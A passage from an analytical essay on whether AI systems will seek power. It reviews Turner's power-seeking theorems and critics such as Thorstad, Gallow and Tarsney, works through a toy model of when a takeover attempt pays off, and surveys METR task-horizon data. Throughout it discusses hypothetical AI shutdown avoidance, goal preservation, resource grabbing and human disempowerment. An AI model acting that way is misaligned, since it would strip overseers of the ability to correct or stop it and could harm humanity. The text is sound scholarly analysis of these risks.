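A planner that looks two steps ahead goes to the best of the four states. Each is equally likely to be the best, and three of them lie beyond the junction, so the planner continues in three cases out of four. With *n* end states beyond the junction, it continues with this probability:

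P(continue) = *n* / (*n* + 1)

The figure is 90% with nine end states and 99% with ninety-nine. The planner continues because the end state it values most is usually one it can reach only by continuing, even though it places no value on survival itself.

| System | How it chooses at the fork | How often it continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-step planner | Heads for the best of the four final states | 3/4 of cases |
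| Random mover | Tosses a coin | 1/2 of cases |
| One-step planner | Compares stopping with the junction | Never, because the junction is worth nothing |

The one-step planner may be excellent at comparing the options it can see, but it has no reason to continue.

Patience matters as well as foresight. Suppose the two-step planner discounts each step of delay by a factor γ, as in the earlier formula for reward. The end states are one step further away than stopping, so it continues only if γ times the best of their values is greater than the value of stopping. With values spread evenly between 0 and 100, this happens with probability γ × 3/4. If γ is 0.9, the planner continues in 67.5% of cases. If γ is 0.5, it continues in only 37.5%.

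In this example, the system's tendency to continue doesn't depend on how well it optimises. A planner that always headed for the *worst* final state would also continue three times out of four, because the worst state is equally likely to be any of the four. So would one that picked a final state at random and went there. All three systems usually continue because their planning horizon extends to the final states, most of which are beyond the junction.

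### The power-seeking theorems

Alex Turner and colleagues (2021) proved a general result of this kind in *Optimal policies tend to seek power*. They describe the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one to another and a reward for being in each. Their definition of power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. In the form that Thorstad gives, the power of a state *s* is:

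Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*<sub>max</sub>(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

*V*<sub>max</sub>(*s*) is the largest discounted sum of rewards the system can collect starting from *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*), the reward for being in *s* now, because the system can no longer change it. E is the average over the reward functions the system might have, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

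In the example, the fraction cancels, so the power of the stopped state is the average value of one random draw, which is 50. The junction has more power because it offers more choice. Its power is the average of the best of three draws, which is 75.

The first theorem is that a state with more options has at least as much power for "most" reward functions. Turner and colleagues count a state's options by the different patterns of future visits it allows. One state has at least as many options as another if we can relabel some states so that its patterns include all of the other's. "Most" means that if we assign any set of rewards to the states in every possible order, at least as many of these arrangements give more power to the state with more options as to the other. In the example, four different values can be assigned to the four final states in 24 ways. The highest value belongs to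 stopping in 6 of them and lies beyond the junction in the other 18.

By the second theorem, if two actions lead to separate regions, and one region includes a copy of what the other offers, moving into the larger region is at least as likely to be optimal, again for most rewards. The copy has to match the timing too, which is why an impatient planner can still prefer to stop in the example. Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with a system that can enter a room on the left, enter a slightly better connected room on the right, or shut down. Going right tends to be better than going left, and both tend to be better than shutting down, because the system can't leave shutdown.

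"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" concludes that agents that maximise average reward would generally prevent us from deactivating them if they physically could. It also conjectures, by extrapolation rather than proof, that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Assuming optimal behaviour is an obvious limitation, since no real system behaves optimally. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) removed this assumption in *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*. A decision-maker is retargetable, roughly, if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose the two-step planner stops because stopping has the highest value. Swapping that value with the value of any of the three end states makes the planner continue, so for every arrangement in which it stops, there are three in which it continues.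 Swapping values doesn't affect the random mover, which doesn't use them, or the one-step planner, which doesn't plan far enough ahead to reach the end states.

The condition covers systems that settle for any outcome that is good enough. It can also cover a training process, in which case the "goal" is whatever the developers reward. Suppose developers train a weak agent, made entirely of habits, to go through the fork, and the best reward lies beyond it. The system will learn a habit of continuing, although it never compares outcomes. For most rewards the developers might have chosen, a good training process would produce this habit.

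But a system that has learned to carry on when faced with a familiar choice will not necessarily resist an unfamiliar attempt to shut it down. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) address new situations in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. Many different goals fit the rewards that a system received in training but assign different values to states it has never encountered. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the system has learned one of these goals and then, in a new situation, has to choose between shutting down and carrying on. Because training has not fixed the values of the new states, they can rearrange those values as before. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that the system is likely to avoid shutdown.

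This result is the closest of the three to what the disempowerment argument requires, but it also assumes the most about the system's agency. The proof applies only if the system has learned a goal that ranks states it has never encountered, and a system that acts only from habit has no such ranking.

We can also learn little from any of these results about systems with narrow goals. In the example, the four values are independent random numbers, so the system almost always prefers one final state to the others. A stock-ordering system whose goals concern only tonight's list might value all four states equally if it reaches the fork after finishing the list. It would then have no reason to continue or to stop, and rearranging the equal values would not give it one. Drawing the values at random gives the system preferences about every possible future, and whether a weak agent would have such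 preferences is part of the dispute.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

Thorstad accepts the mathematics but denies that it supports the claim that AI systems will seek power to a catastrophic degree, the strongest of the three versions of instrumental convergence he distinguishes.

One of Thorstad's objections is that the theorems concern avoiding shutdown, which is not the same as disempowering humanity. An agent could have plenty of power in Turner's sense and use it to save the whales. Thorstad agrees that resistance to shutdown would explain why we couldn't just turn off an AI system that was already trying to take over, but it doesn't explain why the system would try in the first place. He also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might *close off* options for the system, for example by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

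His second objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states in each of which the system does something harmless, like counting sheep. The system can move freely within the network but can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the earlier example, if "stop" led to nine dream states, the planner would continue in only 3 cases out of 12.

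Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive answers. If the system would enter Dreamland, the danger has an easy solution. If it would instead value all the dream states alike because they are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do, and the original result loses its force too.

The second answer is surely right, and a defender can accept it. The system learned its goals from tasks in the outside world, so the outside world contains more things it might have learned to care about than Dreamland does. This is a sensible reason to expect most goals to favour staying active, but it is a claim about which goals training produces, and it is equally strong without the theorem.

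His third objection is that we can't infer how a particular agent will behave from facts about rearranged values, because an agent acts on the values it has. To get from "most arrangements favour avoiding shutdown" to "this system will probably avoid shutdown", we have to assume that the system could easily have had any of the other arrangements. Thorstad compares his own choice when he meets an old lady who wants to cross the street. He values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four acts, 18 rank a crime highest. This is the same proportion as in the case of stopping or continuing, but nobody would conclude that a passer-by has a 75% chance of being a criminal. Thorstad didn't get his values at random from his upbringing, and developers don't assign an AI system's values at random either.

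This is the most damaging of the three objections because it applies to any attempt to read the fractions as probabilities. Krakovna and Kramar partly answer it by considering only goals that fit the training. But someone who learned to help old ladies in one street will usually help them in the next, even though robbing them there would also be consistent with everything she did before. How AI systems generalise likewise depends on the methods actually used to train them.

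In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) also points out that many of these models describe a being clever enough to overcome humanity but represent its mind with tools too simple to describe a human one. They assume almost nothing about the people who design it, and they leave out moral understanding, although existing systems can already reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements. Defenders usually answer the last point by separating knowledge from motivation, since a system could know that we would object and still not care. Thorstad agrees that this is possible but wants an argument that it is likely.

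Despite these objections, the theorems still support a conditional claim. If a system cares about what happens after the point when we would like to switch it off, then stopping is one of many possible futures, and it would be a coincidence if it were the one the system most preferred. This holds even if the system is an imperfect optimiser, but the theorems don't show how many AI systems will care about what happens after that point.

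### The chess engine

Chess engines are a good test of whether strong optimisation can make a weak agent dangerous, because they optimise so well within chess that no human can beat them.

A chess engine seeks power in a sense. It protects its queen, takes control of the centre and limits its opponent's good moves, because these things help in almost any position. This is instrumental convergence, but here strong optimisation produces it only within the game. The engine does nothing to stop you from tipping over the board or unplugging the computer, and making it a thousand times faster would only improve its chess.

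The chess engine tries to win only by playing chess, for three reasons. Its only actions are chess moves, it has no information about anything except the board, and its evaluation ranks only chess positions. Broad training removes the first two restrictions. A system trained on most of what people have written, and able to write programs and send messages, has learned that people can unplug computers. If such a system had the goal of winning a game of chess, it could in principle threaten its opponent.

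The effect of broad training on the third restriction, the goal, is less clear. Training on a thousand kinds of task could produce a thousand small goals, each of which lapses when its task ends, or one large goal that all the tasks happened to serve. Soares's argument about obstacles doesn't favour the second result over the first, because a system can be very persistent during a task and stop pursuing the goal afterwards.

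However, a small goal is not necessarily safe. Soares and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen illustrated this in 2015 with a model that Thorstad also examines. They divide the universe into regions. An agent gives each region a value that depends on its condition, tries to maximise the total, and can move resources between regions. Suppose the agent doesn't care about one region, and can take resources from it without a net loss and use them to gain value elsewhere. They prove that every optimal strategy then exploits that region. If the agent does care about the region, but only up to some limit *c*, it will still exploit it when the gain elsewhere is greater than *c*.

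An agent that cares only about one shop might strip the rest of the world to benefit it. A narrow goal can therefore require very wide-ranging means. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, since people also use up things they care little about, as he does when he grinds coffee beans every morning. He adds that designers could give the human region a large weight, in which case the same theorems would describe an agent that moves resources towards humans. This answer assumes that designers can choose what the system values, which people who worry about misalignment doubt.

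The model also shows that a small goal is harmless when extra resources wouldn't help achieve it, because the agent then has no reason to take them. A stock list needs only a little computing power, but an agent keeping one house standing for two hundred years could always use another guard or reserve fund. The danger therefore depends more on whether extra resources keep helping, as they often do over a long period, than on how much of the world the goal concerns.

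Strong optimisation can also make a system withdraw from the world. If you told a very capable system never to lose a game of chess, its best strategy might be never to play one. Tom Murphy wrote a program that learned to play video games. When it was about to lose at Tetris, it paused the game and left it paused.

### Is strong optimisation just strong agency?

"Strong optimisation" can mean searching very well among a given set of options, as the chess engine does, or bringing about a result in the open world despite any obstacles, including unforeseen ones. Only the first is compatible with agency that is weak in every respect, and the chess engine shows that this kind of optimisation isn't enough for seeking power over people.

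The second meaning already includes much of strong agency. To overcome unforeseen obstacles, a system must be flexible. If the task takes a year, the system needs a long horizon or an equivalent. If it overcomes opposition from the people who gave it the task, it must keep pursuing the goal after they withdraw it. Someone who says that a strongly optimising weak agent will resist its owners is therefore describing a system with at least three of the five components of strong agency.

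A defender can accept this, because her argument doesn't require the machine to be a weak agent in every respect. She claims that people are paying for machines that finish long and difficult tasks, and that these machines will have the dangerous components because they couldn't finish the tasks without them. This would be a bridge premise of the first kind, linking weak agency to strong agency through competence, and it would make the argument valid. It is also a better reason to expect strong agency than a theorem about coherence, because it concerns work that companies want done.

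The claim is plausible for flexibility, but less so for persistence against the owner's wishes. Suppose an AI system works on a project for six months, and every hour a supervisor scores its latest actions by how useful they seem for the project. The project gets around obstacles and makes steady progress, but the system may care only about its next score, while the supervisor does the long-term planning. Many companies similarly rely on managers to plan for next year while employees think about this week. Hourly scoring might produce worse results than training on the final outcome, in which case companies will be tempted to switch.

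Critics of Soares's post found that "want" is ambiguous in much the same way as "agent". If you ask a language model for the best way to get some result, and keep asking as circumstances change, the model and the questions together will work around obstacles. By Soares's behavioural definition, the combination wants the result. But you can make it want something else by typing a different sentence, and a want that users can change so easily gives the system no reason to resist them. The argument that a system will work against people as well as around obstacles requires a want that its users can't change, and Soares's definition doesn't distinguish that kind of want from one they can.

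Some defenders reply that we should first ask whether AI systems want things, and then ask separately whether people will be able to see and change what they want. These defenders think that systems that can do long tasks do want things. They agree that the situation would be much safer if people could see and change what the systems want. But they doubt that people will keep this ability, because developers increasingly train AI systems by rewarding results, and a goal that forms during such training may not appear in any instruction that a user could edit.

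The disagreement can therefore be partly tested. If Soares is right, systems should become harder to redirect as they get better at long tasks, at least when the new instruction conflicts with what they are already doing. If a system can work around every obstacle for a month and still drop the task as soon as its user changes her mind, then competence at long tasks doesn't produce the kind of persistence the argument depends on.

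## How much agency does disempowering humanity require?

An AI system that wouldn't drop a task when its user changed her mind could do serious damage, but that damage would fall far short of ending human control over the future. To see how much agency disempowerment requires, we can work backwards from it.

Humanity might lose control without any unified AI agent. But a single AI system that set out to disempower humanity would need a lot of flexibility, because people would respond in ways it couldn't list in advance. It would need enough persistence to keep to its plan throughout the attempt, and enough unity that its parts didn't undo each other's work. Its horizon would have to extend beyond the end of the attempt, or it would have no reason to begin. It might need very little scope, since an agent that cares only about one house could still want to control the town around it.

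How much persistence is required depends on the form disempowerment takes. Extinction is permanent even if the system that caused it stops pursuing its goal the next day. If people survive without power, something has to keep them from regaining it, perhaps for centuries.

An AI system could also become very powerful without disempowering humanity. If it controlled most of the world's shipping, people could still hold elections, grow food and decide what to build next. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what would have to be true for AI systems' gains in power to lead to human disempowerment. According to Thorstad, Bales distinguishes three notions of disempowerment and argues that many of the possibilities fall well short of an existential catastrophe.

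### How much an agent must want power

Disempowerment requires the strongest of Thorstad's three versions of the instrumental convergence thesis, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The weaker versions claim only that power would help with many goals (Goal Realization) and that many agents would pursue some of it (Goal Pursuit). An agent can pursue some money without going to extremes for it, as Thorstad does when he hopes to receive his salary every month but wouldn't rob a bank. Hardly anyone seeks total control over the world, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people find the prospect unappealing, not just because they expect to fail.

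He describes two kinds of misalignment that could lead an agent to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. In "catastrophic underweighting", the agent treats human disempowerment as much less bad than it should. For example, a revenue system might count it as a minor legal expense. In "rapid swamping", the agent may strongly dislike disempowering people, but it could realistically achieve enough of something else it values to outweigh that dislike. Both concern the weights an agent gives to different outcomes. Strong agency is therefore not enough for disempowerment, because an agent with all five components might still give human control enough weight to leave it alone.

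Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors this large. He points out that many of the known cases of AI systems learning the wrong goal involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to open chests with keys and then collected keys while ignoring the chests. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model answered that it would not, because this would cause unnecessary harm.

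The answer is some evidence that a language model can interpret a crude instruction sensibly, but weaker evidence of what an agent would do three months into a real project, when the harmful step might be less obvious and nobody would be asking about it.

### Robust plans and control over resources

"Power" can be as ambiguous as "agent". Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish three notions:

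- Resource control power is control over things that matter to humanity, including money, raw materials and other people's decisions. The President of the United States has a great deal of it.
- Goal robust power is being well placed to achieve a particular goal whatever happens. If two people are taking a bus to the airport and only one could afford a taxi if the bus broke down, that person has more of it.
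- Goal agnostic power is being well placed to achieve many different goals. It helps an observer make predictions about an agent whose goals she doesn't know.

Levinstein and Rushing expect capable agents with distant goals to seek goal robust power. But the danger to humanity comes mainly from resource control, and an agent can often make its plans robust without that control. In their example, a great mathematician who wants to spend her life proving theorems would cross the street to collect $10 million, but might not give up years of mathematics to get rich. Similarly, becoming president would give someone enormous control over resources, but would get in the way if he wanted to play professional baseball.

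On their account, seeking goal-robust power takes four abilities. An agent must distinguish how the world is from how it wants the world to be, judge how easily its plans could fail, work backwards from its goal to what would have to be true first, and break those conditions down into smaller ones. These abilities require flexibility and some horizon, but not a goal of wide scope.

Levinstein and Rushing argue that an agent with these abilities might find better options than seizing resources. They imagine an AI system that wants to calculate the digits of π. Turning as much matter as possible into computers might be the fastest method, but rival AI systems, alien civilisations or cosmic accidents could interrupt it. The system might prefer to engineer hardy microbes that calculate π and spread them through the galaxy. Or it might decide that it needs an economy that can keep producing and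 improving computers, but doesn't need to own the factories.

This example only partly supports their conclusion. A system that depended on the human economy would have a reason not to wreck it, but might also want control over how people ran it. And if people could switch the system off, a robust plan would have to account for that.

Levinstein and Rushing accept that taking over the world could sometimes be among an AI system's best plans. The system might see humans as a threat to its survival, or need huge amounts of a material that we need too. It might also kill people as a side effect, as people kill animals when they develop land. Levinstein and Rushing think we should be agnostic about whether takeover is among the best plans unless we know the system's goal and how it could robustly achieve it. They personally estimate a 25% chance that an advanced AI system would seek power in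 a way that threatens humanity's existence. They don't calculate this figure from a model, so it is best read as a summary of their uncertainty.

### What we can predict from random goals

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires. He assumes that its desires are a random sample from all possible desires and that it always chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

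Such an agent won't necessarily pursue everything that would help it achieve its goals. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail. Similarly, if an AI system's only goal is to bring you milk as soon as possible, gathering resources first would only delay the milk.

If the agent makes a single choice between two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either one. With three or more options, Gallow finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, if the values of different outcomes follow the same bell-shaped distribution. The expected value of an act that could lead to a hundred outcomes is an average of a hundred random numbers, so it will usually be middling. An act with one certain outcome is more likely to have an extreme value, so it is more likely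 to be the best or worst option.

He also finds a bias towards acts that leave more choices for later, as in the earlier example of stopping or continuing. But he points out that a preference for having more choices isn't a preference for survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Most of its possible plans begin with a round of roulette, so random desires are much more likely to favour playing than taking the safe option.

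Finally, Gallow finds that in many decisions an agent is more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose an agent is about to choose between *a* and *b*, but could first adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. It might care which desires it has as well as which outcome it gets, so there are three possible results: keeping its desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, or changing them and getting *a*. If it values these independently and at random, each is equally likely to be the one it values most, so it will keep its desires in two cases out of three.

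Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) challenge this apparent reason to expect persistence. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose that in March a man wants to learn Greek, and in April he no longer does. If he has stopped studying by April, he isn't neglecting a goal he still has. Similarly, an AI system could abandon its goal without being irrational at any point. If they are right, greater intelligence won't automatically make an AI system persistent, although training still might.

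Even where Gallow finds a bias, the act it favours may still be unlikely. If you ask someone to pick a number between one and a billion, 500,000,000 is a more likely answer than 456,034, but both are very unlikely. The biases can also conflict. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said there are more plans in which an agent seeks power, but these plans leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in the decision they were discussing.

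A critic in the discussion complained that none of Gallow's models included anything like the means Bostrom lists, such as acquiring resources. Gallow replied that he was trying to prove things about every model, not a particular one. This makes his conclusions very general, but also weak, because they have to cover decisions in which more resources would be useless.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis. He treats power as the ability to affect the probabilities of different outcomes. If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first position improves on the second in every direction, as having more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least some small risk to get there.

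Most real choices open some possibilities to an agent and close others, so it may be unclear which resulting position gives it more power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other two equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 60%, leaving the others at 20% each. Which position the agent prefers depends on how many outcomes it values. If it values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, its best expected value is 1 in the first position and 0.8 in the second. If it values only one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, its best expected value is 0.5 in the first position and 0.6 in the second.

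Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no complete ranking of positions by power can always predict which one an agent with random goals is more likely to choose. We also need to know something about the agent's goals.

This problem matters less when an agent is close to absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position could be better for achieving a goal, whatever the goal is. Absolute power is probably impossible, but nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive. An agent with a good chance of getting it would be tempted to try, unless it already had very good prospects or the downsides of trying were too great. In a world with many powerful rivals, where no agent could hope for such control, knowing that power is generally useful would be much less help in predicting what an agent will do.

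Tarsney assumes a great deal of unity and persistence, since his agents rank all outcomes on one scale and are certain that their ranking won't change. He also leaves open when gaining power means taking it from others. For example, if everyone in a group of friends would accept any pizza topping that any other member suggested, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. People and AI systems with conflicting goals are unlikely to defer to each other in this way.

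He also leaves for future work the question of how often an agent would seek power if its chance of success were limited and failing would have bad consequences.

### An illustration of horizon and persistence

A simple model with invented numbers can show how horizon and persistence affect that decision. Suppose an agent cares about the next *T* steps, where a step might be a day. It can earn 1 unit of whatever it values at each step, or it can spend the first *k* steps earning nothing while it tries to gain power. It succeeds with probability *p*, in which case it earns *m* units at every remaining step. If it fails, it gets nothing.

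Ordinary work is worth *T*, while the attempt has an expected value of *pm*(*T* − *k*). The attempt is worth making if *pm* is greater than 1 and:

*T* > *pmk* / (*pm* − 1)

Suppose the attempt takes 100 steps and success would multiply the agent's earnings by 10. If success is certain, the attempt is worth making when the agent's goal covers more than about 111 steps. If the chance of success is 50%, the goal has to cover more than 125. The pricing program's goal covers only one night, so an attempt that took 100 nights could never be worth making.

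Now suppose success depends entirely on persistence. At each step, the agent keeps to its plan with probability *q*, and a single lapse ruins the attempt. Its chance of success is then *p* = *q*<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Case | Chance of success | The attempt pays if *T* is greater than |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certain success | 100% | about 111 steps |
| Even odds | 50% | 125 steps |
| Keeps to the plan with probability 0.99 per step | about 37% | about 138 steps |
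| Keeps to the plan with probability 0.95 per step | about 0.6% | no value: it never pays |

An agent that keeps to its plan 95% of the time will almost certainly lapse at some point in 100 steps. With these numbers, the attempt can be worthwhile only if *q* is greater than about 0.977. Below that, a longer horizon doesn't help, because the chance of success is too low.

The multiplier *m* measures how much power would help with the agent's goal. If more resources wouldn't improve tonight's stock list, *m* is 1 and seeking power is never worthwhile. If power would raise an agent's earnings by only a tenth, the agent would have to care about more than 1,100 steps for the attempt to be worthwhile, even if success were certain. This may be one reason the mathematician doesn't spend years getting rich.

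An agent may also care about the harm it would cause. Suppose it is certain to succeed and cares about 200 steps. The attempt would bring it 10 × 100 = 1,000 units, compared with 200 from ordinary work, so it would refuse if it weighed the harm to humans at more than 800 units. If it cared about 1,000 steps, the attempt would bring it 9,000 units, compared with 1,000 from ordinary work, and it would refuse only if it weighed the harm at more than 8,000.

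This is a simple form of Thorstad's rapid swamping. A longer horizon can make power worth more to an agent without changing how much it dislikes harming people, so a dislike that restrains it on short projects may not restrain it on long ones. An agent that refused to harm people whatever the reward would still be restrained on long projects. Tarsney allows that an agent might have an equally absolute aversion to seeking power, but his main results don't include one.

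In the model, how much agency disempowerment requires also depends on how capable the system is. If the agent could gain the same power in 5 steps instead of 100, and was certain to succeed, the attempt would be worthwhile for any horizon longer than about 5.6 steps. An agent that keeps to its plan with probability 0.95 per step would have about a 77% chance of success, so it would need only a slightly longer horizon. Greater ability can therefore make up for a short horizon or weak persistence, but the agent still has to notice the opportunity and value what power would bring.

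The assumption that one lapse ruins the whole attempt matters a great deal. A flexible agent might notice its lapse and return to its plan. If each lapse added only one step, the agent that lapses 5% of the time would need about 105 steps on average to finish, instead of 100. The attempt would then be worthwhile if the agent cared about more than roughly 117 steps, whereas without error recovery it never would be.

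The model also leaves out copies that share a plan. If one copy drops the task, another might read its notes and continue, just as a company can finish a project after everyone who started it has left. The group could then be much more persistent than any of its members.

Finally, an agent might try to gain power even when the attempt isn't worth the risk. It might overestimate its chances, value power for its own sake or repeat a habit it learned in training. If an agent keeps to a 100-step plan with probability 0.95 per step and can't recover from a lapse, its chance of success is about 0.6%. But if a hundred such agents tried independently, and the early failures didn't alert anyone, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 45%.

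## Which components of agency do current AI systems show?

The numbers in that model are invented, but researchers have begun to measure how real AI systems handle long tasks, how consistently they pursue a goal, and how far they will go to reach it. The most thorough measurements are of the length of tasks the systems can finish.

### How long a task can an AI system finish?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a figure called the time horizon. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a system's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. The length is the time a human expert would need. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve to the results.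 We can write the curve like this:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)<sup>β</sup>)

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 16 hours and β is 1, a round number chosen for illustration. The longest task the system can do then depends heavily on how reliable it has to be:

| Required chance of success | Longest task, in human time |
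| --- | --- |
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | about 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | about 10 minutes |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. Even at the 50% horizon, success varies a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

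In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model's 50% horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and estimating it requires enough long tasks that the model fails. METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, had already enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. Mistakes about task length matter most at this end of the range. In a March 2026 note on its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) suggested that correcting these mistakes might lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

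METR has since added much longer tasks, and the results appeared in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), relaying an account in MIT Technology Review, reports that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task leading models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are third-hand, so they are best treated as approximate.

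Success rates inside companies are much lower than a week-long horizon would suggest. According to OpenAI figures reported by the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. With a 40-hour horizon and β still equal to 1, the curve predicts 87% for a six-hour task. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, so its figures don't measure the models' abilities alone. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that forecasters have greatly overestimated how long a task AI can handle, because real work is messier than benchmark tasks, which researchers can score mechanically.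 Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee.

A doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress at every length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer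 by sight, and estimated Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

### Long tasks and long-term goals

METR's "time horizon" measures how difficult a task is, and METR warns that it doesn't measure how long an AI agent can act by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so an agent might need only four hours for a task that takes an expert sixteen. The figure is also easy to confuse with horizon as a component of agency, which is how far ahead a system looks.

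A high score does show some ability to plan. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up and finish in an hour. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new problem that you can understand only if you remember what you have already tried. To succeed, an agent must keep pursuing its goal and find new methods when the old ones fail. Success is therefore good evidence of flexibility, and of persistence for as long as the task lasts.

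METR's figure is very weak evidence of what the agent wants to happen after a task ends. METR's tasks are self-contained, and an automatic test decides whether the agent has succeeded. A contractor who rewires an office in a week has shown that she can plan a week's work, but we can't tell whether she cares what happens to the building next year. In the earlier model of an attempt to gain power, the agent's decision depended on *T*, the number of future steps it cared about. METR's figure does not estimate *T*. To measure *T*, researchers could let an agent choose between doing today's task well and gaining something useful only next month, without telling it to care about next month.

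Flexibility also varies more across tasks than is apparent from the headline figures. METR's November update included work that requires judgement. METR's staff considered none of the new evaluations the models designed useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring the training of other models, but only 29% of jobs that involved building environments for training and testing them. An AI system trying to take control from people would face many problems whose solutions are harder to check, such as deciding whom it could safely approach for help. If current systems are much worse at these problems, their scores on software tasks overstate how well they would do.

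### A key without a door

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies goal-directedness in a setting simple enough for the researchers to calculate the best move at every step. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, to move through square grids to a marked goal. The model could see the whole grid, including the walls. The researchers generated 300 grids, ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 cells, and ran the model ten times on each.

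The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated a grid, reflected it, or swapped the start with the goal. This suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to familiar layouts. It has weak agency in this setting, because an observer who assumes that it wants to reach the goal can predict most of its moves.

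The researchers then added a key. In some grids the model needed it to get through a locked door, while in others the key had no use.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A key and a locked door | 100% | 100% |
| A key but no door | 98.9% | 17.0% |
| Two equally short paths, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | (no key) |

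The first row shows the model pursuing an instrumental goal successfully. In the second row, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Perhaps it had learned from its training data that keys are usually worth having. We could describe this as a habit or as a second, weaker goal, and we can't tell which from the behaviour alone. Either way, the model lacks complete unity, but the distraction rarely stopped it from reaching the goal.

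Arghal and colleagues also examined the model's internal activity using "probes", simple programs trained to read particular information from it. The probes recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, and plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this information. Its internal activity contained more of the map and longer plans before it reasoned in words, and related more to the next move afterwards. This is some evidence that the model represents where it is going instead of just reacting to each position. It is weaker evidence of long-term planning, because the mazes were small and the model had nothing to remember. When the researchers hid part of the grid, even leading language models did badly and often retraced their steps.

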